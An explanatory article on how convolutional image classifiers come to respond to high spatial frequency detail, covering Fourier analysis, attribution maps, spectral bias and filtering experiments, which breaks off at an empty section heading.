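# High spatial frequency features in convolutional networks: how training produces them and why attribution maps show them

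## Spatial frequency, convolutional networks and attribution maps

A convolutional neural network processes images by sliding small grids of weights across them. These networks became the dominant method of automatic image recognition in the years after 2012 and are still widely used. They respond to detail that people hardly notice, such as the weave of a fabric, the grain of a camera sensor, or brightness that changes from one pixel to the next. Such fine detail is said to have high spatial frequency. Some researchers study what networks learn from it. Others study attribution maps, which engineers use to find out which pixels mattered to a network's decision, because these maps are also full of fine detail.

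An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel of an image by its contribution to a network's answer. When a network correctly labels a photograph of a dog on grass, the simplest kind of map often looks like scattered grain, with bright specks next to dark ones and many of them on the grass. One would expect solid patches of high scores over the dog's head or body. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) lean towards attributing the grain to a structural property of the network rather than to noise, since common networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) treat it as contamination and filter it out. Both groups make their arguments in terms of Fourier analysis.

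### An image as a sum of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of sine waves, each with its own frequency, amplitude (height) and phase (sideways shift). It loses no information, because the inverse transform recovers the original signal from the waves (Nayar, 2022, *Image Processing II*). In an image, the waves are parallel stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark and can have any angle and spacing. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives the example of a woodland scene, where large structures such as tree trunks contribute power at low frequencies and the detail of leaves adds power at high ones.

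Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, a study of image-generating networks, write the transform of an N × N image I in the standard way:

F(k, l) = Σₘ Σₙ I(m, n) · e^(−2πi(km + ln)/N)

Both sums run from 0 to N − 1. The indices m and n identify a pixel, while k and l count the complete cycles a wave makes across the image in each direction, so their unit is cycles per image. Dividing k or l by N gives cycles per pixel. Each F(k, l) is a complex number that encodes amplitude and phase. Its absolute value is the amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is the power. Values of k above N/2 represent negative frequencies, so k = N − 1 is equivalent to k = −1.

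The finest stripes a pixel grid can represent alternate between light and dark at every pixel, which is one cycle every two pixels, or N/2 cycles per image across N pixels. This maximum is called the Nyquist limit. The lecture notes *Linear Filters, Sampling, & Fourier Analysis* state the underlying theorem as a requirement that samples be closer together than half a wavelength of the highest frequency in the signal. Many classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, take images 224 pixels on each side. Their limit is 112 cycles per image along a row or column, and about 158 along a diagonal, where the horizontal and vertical frequencies can both be at their maximum.

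Plots of the transform usually put zero frequency, which carries the average brightness, at the centre, and frequency rises outward from there. A circle around the centre then separates slow waves from fast ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split images this way at a chosen radius r, with k and l measured from the centre:

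- low-frequency component: keep F(k, l) where √(k² + l²) ≤ r, and set the rest to zero
- high-frequency component: keep F(k, l) where √(k² + l²) > r, and set the rest to zero

The inverse transform turns each part back into an image, and the two images add up to the original. For a colour image, the procedure runs on each channel separately.

For example, suppose every row of a 4 × 4 image is 9, 5, 7, 3. Because the rows are identical, any wave that varies from top to bottom has a coefficient of zero. The non-zero coefficients are 96 at zero frequency, 8 − 8i and 8 + 8i at one cycle (one for each direction), and 32 at two cycles, the Nyquist limit. With r = 1, the high-frequency component keeps only the 32, and the inverse transform, which divides by the 16 pixels, gives rows of +2, −2, +2, −2. The low-frequency component has rows of 7, 7, 5, 5, so its left half is brighter than its right.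 Adding the two components gives the original rows.

Wang and colleagues show examples from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, split into low and high frequencies at r = 12. People can barely make out anything in the high-frequency images. Although more than half of the 1,024 coefficients lie outside a circle of that radius, those coefficients are small.

Natural photographs concentrate their power at low frequencies, so their high-frequency components are small. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, credit this finding to 1987 papers by Field and by Burton and Moorhead, and also show it in CIFAR-10. The usual estimate is that power falls as about 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. *The Shape of Events* (2026) fits a steeper curve to ImageNet, 1/f^2.46, with R² = 0.9993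 over the middle frequencies. At that rate, each doubling of frequency divides the power by about 5.5, and a tenfold rise divides it by almost 290. The fit excludes everything above a quarter of the maximum frequency, where noise and the pixel grid distort the measurement, so the exact exponent is weak evidence about the finest detail.

### What the layers of a network do

A convolutional layer lays a small grid of weights, the kernel, over one patch of the image. It multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this at the next patch. The sums form a new image called a feature map. A layer has many kernels, each of which produces one feature map, and these maps are the input to the next layer.

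Convolving an image with a kernel multiplies the image's Fourier transform by the kernel's (the convolution theorem), so every kernel is a frequency filter. A kernel that averages two neighbouring pixels erases the +2, −2 alternation in the example above, while one that takes half their difference keeps the alternation at full strength and removes the average brightness.

The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the feature map has half as many pixels per side and its Nyquist limit, in cycles per image, is half as high. Pooling layers also shrink feature maps. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, typically 2 × 2, and average pooling keeps the mean. The network applies a non-linear function between layers, most often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU's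 slope changes abruptly at zero, so the slope of the network's output can also change abruptly as the input varies. The last layers convert the final feature maps into one score per class.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on labelled examples. Finding that direction requires the derivative of the error with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output backwards, multiplying at each layer by that layer's derivative. For a ReLU, the derivative is 1 where the input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so the backward signal either passes through unchanged or becomes zero.

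### The input gradient and the methods built on it

Backpropagation can continue past the first layer of weights to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which is the derivative of one output, usually the score of the predicted class, with respect to each pixel. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it as S(x) = ∂y/∂x for an input x and an output y, and credits it to Baehrens and colleagues (2010) and Simonyan and colleagues (2013). The value at a pixel is how fast the score would change if only that pixel became slightly brighter. Because the gradient is local, it can be close to zero at a pixel whose complete removal would change the answer. Taking absolute values and rescaling them gives the simplest attribution map, called Saliency or VanillaGrad.

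White-box methods use the network's gradients, so they need access to its weights. Black-box methods only alter the image and record the new output. Muzellec and colleagues call Grad-CAM a "gray-box" method because it uses gradients from the last layers only. They timed the methods on 100 ImageNet images with ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, running on one Nvidia T4 graphics card.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Type | Seconds per 100 images |
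|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Size of the input gradient at the pixel | White-box | 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | Input gradient times the pixel's own value | White-box | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient along a straight path from a baseline image (often black) to the real one, times the pixel's difference from the baseline | White-box | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over many noisy copies of the image | White-box | 46.6 |
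| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient from an altered backward pass, in which each ReLU also blocks negative signals | White-box | 8.25 |
| Grad-CAM | Sum of the last convolutional feature maps, with weights from the class score's gradient; only positive values count, and interpolation enlarges the small result to image size | Grey-box | 5.24 |
| Occlusion | Fall in the class score when a uniform patch covers the pixel | Black-box | 368 |
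| RISE | Average class score over random masks that leave the pixel visible | Black-box | 626 |

RISE took about 800 times as long as Saliency, because black-box methods run the network hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation. This slowness is a large part of why researchers keep trying to clean up gradient maps instead of abandoning them.

### Two quantities called frequency

Spatial frequency is a property of an image and does not depend on the network that processes it. For example, in an image 224 pixels wide, stripes that shade from black to white and back every 8 pixels have a spatial frequency of 28 cycles per image.

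Function frequency is a property of the network that describes how quickly its output changes as pixel values change. For example, a single pixel can be brightened from 0 to 255 while the rest of the image, which may be plain grey, stays fixed. If the network's answer flips between "cat" and "dog" every few brightness levels, its function frequency in that direction is high, whereas it is low if the scores change gradually.

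A function can respond strongly to high spatial frequencies in an image and still vary at low frequency as the pixel values change. For example, a function that outputs the brightness of one pixel minus the brightness of its neighbour responds most strongly when brightness alternates from each pixel to the next, which is the highest spatial frequency the grid can hold. But its output changes linearly, without oscillating, as either pixel brightens.

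The literature often uses the word "frequency" for both. Li and colleagues distinguish "Input (Image) Frequency" from "Response Frequency", but they use the terms "frequency principle" and "spectral bias" for the tendency to learn low frequencies first in either sense. "Networks learn low frequencies first" can therefore mean that networks learn coarse shapes before fine textures, or that their output starts as a smooth function of the pixel values and becomes more jagged later. An experiment that supports one of these claims does not automatically support the other. Mehrpanah and colleagues draw the distinction geometrically, with one set of waves running across the width and height of the image and the other along the pixel values.

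*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) contains a theorem that the gradient operator is a high-pass filter, meaning that it strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones. An input gradient is taken with respect to pixel values, so the frequencies in the theorem are function frequencies. Using the theorem to explain visible grain in a map requires a further argument.

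### The Fourier signature of an attribution map

An attribution map is an array the size of an image, so it also has a Fourier transform. Muzellec and colleagues computed maps with each method, took the amplitude of each map's transform, and averaged the amplitudes over 1,000 images. They then averaged over all angles at each distance from the centre to get one number per frequency. These numbers form a curve called the method's Fourier signature, which can be summarized by the slope of its best-fitting straight line. The closer this negative slope is to zero, the more power the maps have in fine detail.

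Two textbook transforms from Nayar's lecture help in reading such a curve. The amplitude of a smooth, wide blob drops quickly as frequency rises, while a single bright point on a black background has the same amplitude at every frequency. A map made of isolated specks resembles the bright point.

On ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet50, the white-box maps had more high-frequency power than the black-box maps, and the grey-box maps lay between them. Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and for ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and has no pooling layers. (Their text at one point gives the white-box methods a "lower" slope. By their own definition it has to be a flatter one.)

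Some of this difference comes from how the smoother methods work. Occlusion gives every pixel under a patch the same score, so it cannot show detail finer than the patch except at patch edges. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid. For a 224-pixel image, the last feature maps of ResNet50 measure 7 × 7, which limits them to frequencies of at most 3.5 cycles per image. A smooth map from either method is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored fine detail. Grainy gradient maps are also weak evidence that the network used fine detail, because strided and max-pooling layers add their own patterns during the backward pass. A large gradient at a pixel may also reflect only a small, rapid fluctuation in the output as that pixel's value changes, since differentiation magnifies such fluctuations.

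## How training makes a network sensitive to fine detail

In most experiments that track a convolutional classifier through training, the network learns coarse structure first and fine detail later. Much of this order appears even in a single-layer model with no ReLU, which can be solved exactly.

### The learning rate of a single wave

Take a model that predicts a number y from an image, say +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, by adding up the pixels with one weight each. The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, only rotates the space of images, so the same prediction is also a weighted sum of waves:

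ŷ = Σₖ vₖaₖ

Here aₖ is the amount of wave k in the image and vₖ is the model's weight on that wave. Each wave is a sine or a cosine, which keeps the numbers real. Over the training set, y and every aₖ average zero. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so gradient descent on the pixel weights follows the same path as gradient descent on the vₖ.

Training lowers the mean squared error, L = ½E[(ŷ − y)²], where E is the average over training images. If every pattern is equally likely at every position, which is roughly true of photographs, different waves are uncorrelated. Each weight's derivative then depends on its own wave alone:

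∂L/∂vₖ = λₖvₖ − cₖ

The term λₖ = E[aₖ²] is the wave's variance, which is the same thing as its average power, and cₖ = E[aₖy] is its covariance with the label. The derivative vanishes at vₖ = cₖ/λₖ. Each step of size η multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 1 − ηλₖ, so a weight that starts at zero has this value after t steps:

vₖ(t) = (cₖ/λₖ) · [1 − (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ]

The labels affect only the first factor, the weight's final value. The second factor is the fraction of that value the weight has reached, and for a given step size it depends only on the variance.

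Under the 1/f² rule for photographs, a wave with 16 cycles per image has 1/64 the power of a wave with 2. Suppose the coarse wave has variance 1, the fine wave has variance 1/64, and the step size η is 0.01. The coarse wave's weight gets halfway to its final value in 69 steps, while the fine wave's weight needs about 4,440, or 64 times as many. By step 458, the coarse weight has covered 99% of the distance to its final value and the fine weight has covered 7%. Larger steps do not solve the problem, because any η above 2/λ for the strongest wave makes that wave's weight overshoot further at each step. With the steeper curve that *The Shape of Events* fits to ImageNet, the ratio would be about 167.

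A weight that grows slowly can still end up large. Suppose both waves have the same correlation with the label. Covariance then scales with the square root of the variance, so the fine wave's covariance is an eighth of the coarse one's. The final weight is the covariance divided by the variance, and the fine wave's variance is 64 times smaller, so its final weight is eight times as large. Early in training the coarse weight grows eight times as fast, but the fine weight overtakes it at about step 855, after covering only an eighth of the distance to its final value.

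In a linear model, the weights are the input gradient. Coarse waves therefore dominate the gradient's spectrum early in training, and fine waves dominate it by the end. Fine detail is weak in the images, so it needs a large weight to affect the output. In practice, fine waves probably correlate less with the labels than coarse ones do, and training often stops before the slowest weights converge. Both effects keep the weights on fine detail smaller than in this example.

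### Principal components in deep networks

The principal components of a data set are the directions along which its examples vary, ordered from most variance to least. For photographs they are close to Fourier waves, because image statistics are roughly the same at every position, and the coarse waves come first. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2022) extends the one-layer result to networks with several linear layers. With L layers, each step multiplies the remaining distance along a component by about 1 − ηdL, where d is that component's variance summed over the training images. Extra layers speed up every component by the same factor, so the order does not change. The proof assumes very wide layers and small steps. The formula holds only early in training, but variance continues to govern the rate after that. In the paper's experiments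 with linear networks, the best weights were often larger on low-variance components, as in the example above.

Networks with ReLU do not have one fixed weight per component, so Hacohen and Weinshall tested them indirectly. They trained 100 small convolutional networks on five classes of small mammals. At intervals during training, they measured accuracy on test images rebuilt from only the leading principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then fell. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising for longer, so the networks were still learning the weaker components.

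They also whitened the images, rescaling every component to the same variance. This removed the order completely in linear networks. The effect was smaller in VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. Separately trained copies of a network normally learn individual images in much the same sequence. Whitening cut the correlation between those sequences by about half for the fastest-learned fifth of the images, but by much less over the whole set. Variance seems to control early training in such networks, with other influences taking over later.

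### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit low function frequencies first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range in steps of 5. The input was a single number, not an image, so these were not spatial frequencies. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest.

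Rahaman and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of a ReLU network's output, which consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Rapid oscillation requires steep pieces, which require large weights, and gradient descent enlarges weights only gradually. They also found that when they added small random changes to a trained network's weights, high function frequencies deteriorated much more than low ones.

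An image classifier has thousands of inputs, too many to compute a Fourier transform of its output directly. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, instead added a wave to the labels of CIFAR-10. They moved some probability from the correct class to the other classes, and the amount varied as a sine wave of the image's overall magnitude. Networks learned slow label waves almost immediately but did not learn sufficiently fast ones at all within 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given wave more easily.

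A second test measured function frequency by taking the Fourier transform of the network's outputs as one image was gradually blended into another. As training went on, the frequency rose on paths between different classes and fell on paths within a class. ResNet50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern. The function therefore becomes smoother around each class while the boundaries between classes become sharper, so "smooth first, jagged later" is too simple a description of a real classifier.

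None of this settles the order in which networks learn spatial frequencies. If the label is proportional to the strength of an image's one-pixel checkerboard, spectral bias predicts easy learning because the function is linear, while the variance rule predicts slow learning because photographs contain very little of that pattern. If the label instead flips back and forth with every small rise in the image's average brightness, the two predictions swap. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026), which tracks how networks learn to reconstruct brain-wave signals, calls the order in which input frequencies appear "Spectral Learning Order" and describes it as "analogous but not equivalent" to spectral bias.

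Fridovich-Keil and colleagues connected function frequency to spatial frequency in one experiment. They kept the function frequency of the label wave fixed and varied the label along one spatial frequency at a time, so that it depended on how much of that frequency's stripe pattern an image contained. The network learned the wave most easily along low, non-zero spatial frequencies. They left the cause open, but listed the density of training images along those directions, the low power of fine detail, and the convolutional architecture as candidates. The comparison between spatial frequencies is also not quite equal, because photographs vary little in their fine detail and a label wave of fixed frequency therefore goes through fewer cycles across the data in those directions.

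### True and shuffled labels

Wang and colleagues measured the order in which ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, learns spatial frequencies on CIFAR-10. They trained one copy on the true labels for 100 epochs and another on randomly shuffled labels for 300 epochs, because the second needed longer to reach a similar training accuracy. Throughout training, they tested both copies on low-frequency versions of the training images, with cut-off radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16.

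At radius 4, which leaves only blurred patches of colour, the network with true labels classified about 40% of the images correctly after one epoch. The network with shuffled labels learned almost nothing at that radius throughout training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the preference for low frequencies disappears when the labels no longer match the coarse content of the images.

The one-layer model predicts something similar, even though the labels have no effect on a weight's rate under the variance rule. With n training images and random labels of variance 1, a wave's covariance with the label, cₖ, is pure sampling noise, typically about √(λₖ/n) in size. The share of the label variance that the wave can explain, cₖ²/λₖ, is therefore about 1/n for every wave, coarse or fine. To memorise shuffled labels, the model has to use all the waves equally, including those whose weights converge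 slowly. The coarse weights still converge first, but they account for only a small part of the label variance.

Hacohen and Weinshall found direct evidence for this account in linear networks. Training on ordinary photographs took longer with shuffled labels than with true ones. When the photographs were whitened, training took equally long with both sets of labels.

Wang and colleagues instead propose that people label images by coarse content, so the link between low frequencies and labels generalises best and reduces error fastest. To test this, they trained networks on filtered images and tested them on complete ones. Training on low frequencies up to radius 4 gave 61.7% accuracy, and training on the frequencies above that radius gave 20.0%. With only frequencies above radius 12, accuracy was 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. These numbers probably understate the value of fine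 detail, because a network trained only on high frequencies was never trained on the coarse shading in the complete test images.

### Power in the images and information about the class

In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022), Lin, Gao and Sang tried to separate the two explanations by changing the images. They first tracked ResNet-50 as it trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. After every epoch they computed the derivative of the error with respect to each pixel, took the Fourier transform of the resulting gradient, and averaged the power at each distance from zero frequency. One backward pass is enough for all frequencies, because the gradient for a band of frequencies is that band of the full gradient.

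The peak of this gradient spectrum moved from low through middle to high frequencies within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest during the first 15 epochs. ResNet-18 and a subset of ImageNet gave the same general pattern.

Lin and colleagues interpret the peak as the frequencies the network is learning at that moment. This is uncertain, because downsampling layers add their own fine patterns to gradients and may raise the high end of the spectrum. A fixed artefact would not explain a peak that moves, though the strength of these patterns could change as the weights do. The one-layer example also suggests that a peak at high frequencies need not mean that the network has learned much low-power detail, let alone finished with it. In that example, the gradient becomes larger at the fine wave when the model has covered only an eighth of the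 distance for that wave.

The main experiment used two altered versions of CIFAR-10. In both, trainable convolution filters added high-frequency power until the images matched the same target spectrum, leaving the low frequencies unchanged. One version used the same filters for all images, so the added detail had little to do with the class. The other used separate filters for each class, so the added detail identified the class.

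During the first few epochs the gradient spectra of the two networks developed alike, and averaged over the first three epochs they resembled the spectra of the images. Power in the data therefore influenced the early order whether or not it carried information. The networks' final accuracy on high-frequency components was very different:

| Accuracy on frequencies above radius | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
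|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific detail added | 79.0% | 68.2% | 42.4% | 30.4% | 30.9% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 27.2% | 14.3% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| Class-independent detail added | 20.4% | 15.5% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Only class-specific detail made the high frequencies useful. Adding the same kind of detail to every class lowered accuracy below that on the original images, perhaps because it hid the natural detail. Lin and colleagues tested each network on its own version of the data, so the 68.2% at radius 12 largely measures how well the network found a signal they had added. It does not show that the network learned more from natural texture.

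Lin and colleagues tested the role of the labels more severely by combining the high frequencies of one image with the low frequencies of an image from another class, and keeping the label of the first. The low frequencies were now useless for predicting the label, but they still had most of the power. The gradient spectrum again began at low frequencies and moved to high ones much earlier than usual. On ordinary test images filtered to keep only the frequencies above radius 12, this network reached 64.2% accuracy, against 15.9% for a normally trained network. (The normal network scored 27.2% on the same kind of test in the previous experiment, so differences of a few points mean little here.) When the test images kept only the frequencies up to radius 12, the network trained on mixed images scored 9.5%, no better than guessing.

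Coarse content can also keep a network from learning fine detail that would be more useful. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained ResNet-50 to classify tissue samples, textiles, types of ground and other images in which fine patterns matter more than an object's outline. The networks got most of their accuracy from a few low frequencies. When Şirin and colleagues removed those frequencies from both the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%, barely more than the variation between runs. The one-layer model does not predict such a gain, because with enough training steps every wave gets its best weight. In deep networks, early learning can apparently prevent some of the learning that would have happened later.

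### Small filters

Small kernels are another reason convolutional networks respond to fine detail. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a pattern confined to a few pixels must contain a wide range of frequencies. A 3 × 3 kernel cannot select a narrow band of low frequencies, because even one cycle of such a wave is much wider than the kernel.

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) proves that in networks of linear layers, narrower filters shift the weights of the whole network towards high frequencies, all else being equal. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) proves that when filters are as wide as the image, training favours solutions that use few frequencies, but it does not establish whether these are high or low.

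To test the effect of filter size, Ortega Caro and colleagues planted a faint pattern in every CIFAR-10 image, different for each class and confined to one band of frequencies. They made the pattern much fainter in the high band to allow for the lower power of natural images there. Linear networks score roughly 35 to 41% on CIFAR-10 without any such help, so a score near that level means that the network did not use the pattern. These are the results for linear networks with three hidden layers:

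| Network | Pattern in low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, same weights at every position | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, different weights at each position | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Image-wide filters, same weights at every position | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

A fully connected linear network can represent any linear rule, including the one the small filters found, so it fails in the high band because of how training proceeds. Small filter size alone was not enough, since accuracy fell to 54.7% when the filters did not share weights across positions. Depth also helped, since small shared filters reached only 53.6% in the high band with one hidden layer.

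For a network to become sensitive to high frequencies, the training images must also contain useful information there. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little informative fine detail, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the architectures in adversarial perturbations, the tiny image changes that make a network give a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations had more low-frequency power for vision transformers than for ResNet-18.

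A trained 3 × 3 kernel can respond to fine detail in the image even when its own pattern counts as low frequency within the grid. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) reports that kernels in VGG16 and ResNet50 begin with their energy spread evenly over all the patterns a 3 × 3 grid can hold. After training on ImageNet, most of the energy lies in the constant pattern and in simple gradients from one side to the other. These patterns are low frequency within the grid, but the gradient kernel −1, 0, +1 responds most strongly to stripes that repeat every four pixels. That is 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image, or half the Nyquist limit.

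### The exception in diffusion models

If a small filter handles many frequencies at once, it might also learn them at the same time. This seems to happen in some image generators. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, using a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones.

In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) solved the training dynamics of linear networks that remove noise from images. The weight for each component converges at a rate proportional to λₖ + σ², where λₖ is the component's variance and σ² is the variance of the added noise. When the network generates images by removing noise, a component with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as much training to appear correctly. Fourier waves follow the same rule in convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the image. Sharing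 weights across N positions makes the network learn every wave N times faster but doesn't change the order in which it learns them.

Fully connected networks with non-linear layers behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On artificial data with a known spectrum, learning time was close to inversely proportional to the variance λ. The dependence was weaker on photographs of faces, where learning time scaled as about λ^−0.48 among the components whose variance had to grow during training. At that rate, a component with 1/64 the variance would take about 7 times as long to learn, instead of 64 times.

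The convolutional U-Net, a standard network for diffusion models that shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them, showed almost no such order. The exponent was about zero, and the components that had to grow did so together. Its early samples contained small coherent patches, whereas those from the fully connected network had shown the blurred outline of a face.

Wang and Pehlevan think local filters are the likely cause. Changing one weight in a small kernel changes its response by the same magnitude at every frequency, so training cannot easily adjust low frequencies without also changing high ones. In simulations with linear filters, smaller kernels weakened the tendency to learn high-variance components first, and in some cases reversed it. But locality cannot be the whole explanation, because convolutional networks with only 4 channels (feature maps per layer) still learned these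 components first, while networks with 128 channels learned nearly everything at once.

The exception does not extend to all image generators or all classifiers. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) tracks models trained by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. With the standard loss, they learned high frequencies slowly and still produced too little fine detail at the end of training. The ResNet classifiers trained by Wang and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues learned coarse content first, despite also having small filters.

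### Normalisation, augmentation and other training choices

Batch normalisation rescales each feature map to a standard mean and spread, using the statistics of the current batch of images. Wang and colleagues found that ResNet-18 learned more from both low and high frequencies with batch normalisation than without it. They suggest that it brings weak signals up to the size of strong ones, which would make it a partial form of whitening. In support of this, batch normalisation sped up training least when the images contained only frequencies up to radius 4, and so had little weak detail to amplify.

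The same experiments linked several other training choices to the use of fine detail. Networks trained on larger batches were less sensitive to high frequencies. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent used high frequencies more than those trained with Adam and other methods that adapt the step size for each weight. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial perturbations to the training images, made first-layer kernels smoother and reduced the response to frequencies above radii 12 and 16. Wang and colleagues mostly changed one setting at a time in one basic set-up, so these effects may differ in size in other networks.

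The evidence on augmentation is less consistent. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Wang and colleagues report that it made ResNet-18 use much more high-frequency detail with little change in overall accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that both Mixup and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, mainly increased the gradient at middle frequencies. For frequencies above radius 12, their ResNet-50 scored 18.0% with CutMix, 15.9% without augmentation and 13.4% with Mixup.

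## What trained networks use fine detail for

A network can respond to fine detail without relying on it for its answers. To test whether a network relies on fine detail, researchers alter images and measure how accuracy changes. They filter the test images or the training images, remove or disturb one frequency band at a time, or scramble the phases of the frequency components. Each of these tests measures something slightly different, and some apparent disagreements in the literature come from treating their results as interchangeable.

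### Filtering the test images

The simplest experiment is to train a network on ordinary images and test it on their low- or high-frequency components. Wang and colleagues did this in 2019 with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, splitting the images at radius 12. They presented eight examples in which the network correctly classified the whole image and its high-frequency component but misclassified the low-frequency component. People can barely see anything in the high-frequency component, while the low-frequency component looks to them almost the same as the original.

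These cases show that fine detail can determine a network's prediction, but Wang and colleagues selected them, so they are weak evidence of how often it does. Lin and colleagues conclude that, in general, image classifiers use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

Results for object detection are similar. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and split the test images into low and high frequencies at radius 128. Mean average precision, the standard score for finding and labelling objects, was 35.6% on whole images, 27.5% on low frequencies and 10.7% on high frequencies. Yet in 1,684 of the 5,000 test images, the detector recognised some objects better without the high frequencies, for no reason that people could see.

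Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network could use any faint residue of an image as well as it used the high frequencies. They split images by singular value decomposition, which separates the strongest patterns of rows and columns from the weakest. Far fewer images were classifiable only from the weak part than had been classifiable only from the high frequencies. The network was apparently using a specific signal in the fine detail.

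The comparisons of training methods in the previous section used the same kind of test. Batch normalisation and Mixup both raised ResNet-18's accuracy on high-frequency components, batch normalisation especially at radii 4 and 8. When Wang and colleagues trained networks only on low frequencies, batch normalisation no longer improved accuracy reliably, and its benefit shrank as the radius got smaller. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, made little difference. Of four successive architectures, from LeNet to ResNet, ResNet was the most accurate and tended least to use high frequencies.

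All these comparisons share a weakness, because a high-frequency component is very faint as well as lacking coarse content, and the network was never trained on such images. Low accuracy may mean that the network doesn't use fine detail, or only that it performs poorly on faint images. Mixup could raise accuracy just by improving performance on faint images, because it trains networks on blends in which one image may contribute a tenth of its usual contrast.

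### Training on filtered images

The previous section mentioned the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on one component and tested on whole images. These are the results at all four radii:

| Split radius | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on low frequencies | 61.7% | 71.5% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Trained on high frequencies | 20.0% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 12.8% |

At radius 12, the network trained on low frequencies classified 75.2% of whole images correctly, compared with 10.0% for the network trained on high frequencies. But the high-frequency network classified 98.0% of its own filtered training images correctly. Some of this may be memorisation, since networks of this kind can also memorise shuffled labels. Still, the low score on whole images could mean either that fine detail is useless or that it is useful but the network fails to find it once coarse shading returns.

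The one-layer model from the previous section illustrates the problem. Its prediction is a sum of waves, each multiplied by a weight. If a wave never appears in the training images, its weight gets no updates and keeps its random initial value. When the model is then given whole images, which contain the wave, that random weight adds noise to the prediction. Under the 1/f² rule, a wave with 2 cycles per image has eight times the amplitude of a wave with 16, so leaving it out of training adds eight times as much noise. The test would therefore favour low frequencies even if both components were equally informative about the class.

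Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on the same kind of filtered ImageNet image. Networks given only high frequencies, in images that look nearly blank until their contrast is rescaled, exceeded 50% accuracy on 1,000 classes. Networks given only low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, exceeded 30%. Fine detail evidently contains a lot of information about what is in a photograph.

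Most of that information is also available elsewhere in the image. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images filtered to keep only the lowest frequencies, a 45 × 45 square that extends to 22 cycles per image in each direction and contains about 4% of all coefficients. It reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the same network without the filter. So a network can do fairly well on fine detail alone and nearly as well as usual without it. Matched experiments measure how much information a band contains, but they do not establish which band a network uses when it has both.

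Networks can also use fine detail that is unrelated to the object in the picture. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes networks trained to identify which of several large image collections a picture came from. Their accuracy was 79.2% on frequencies above radius 40 and 70.4% on those below. Cameras, resizing and compression all leave traces in fine detail, which could explain part of the difference.

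### Removing or disturbing one band at a time

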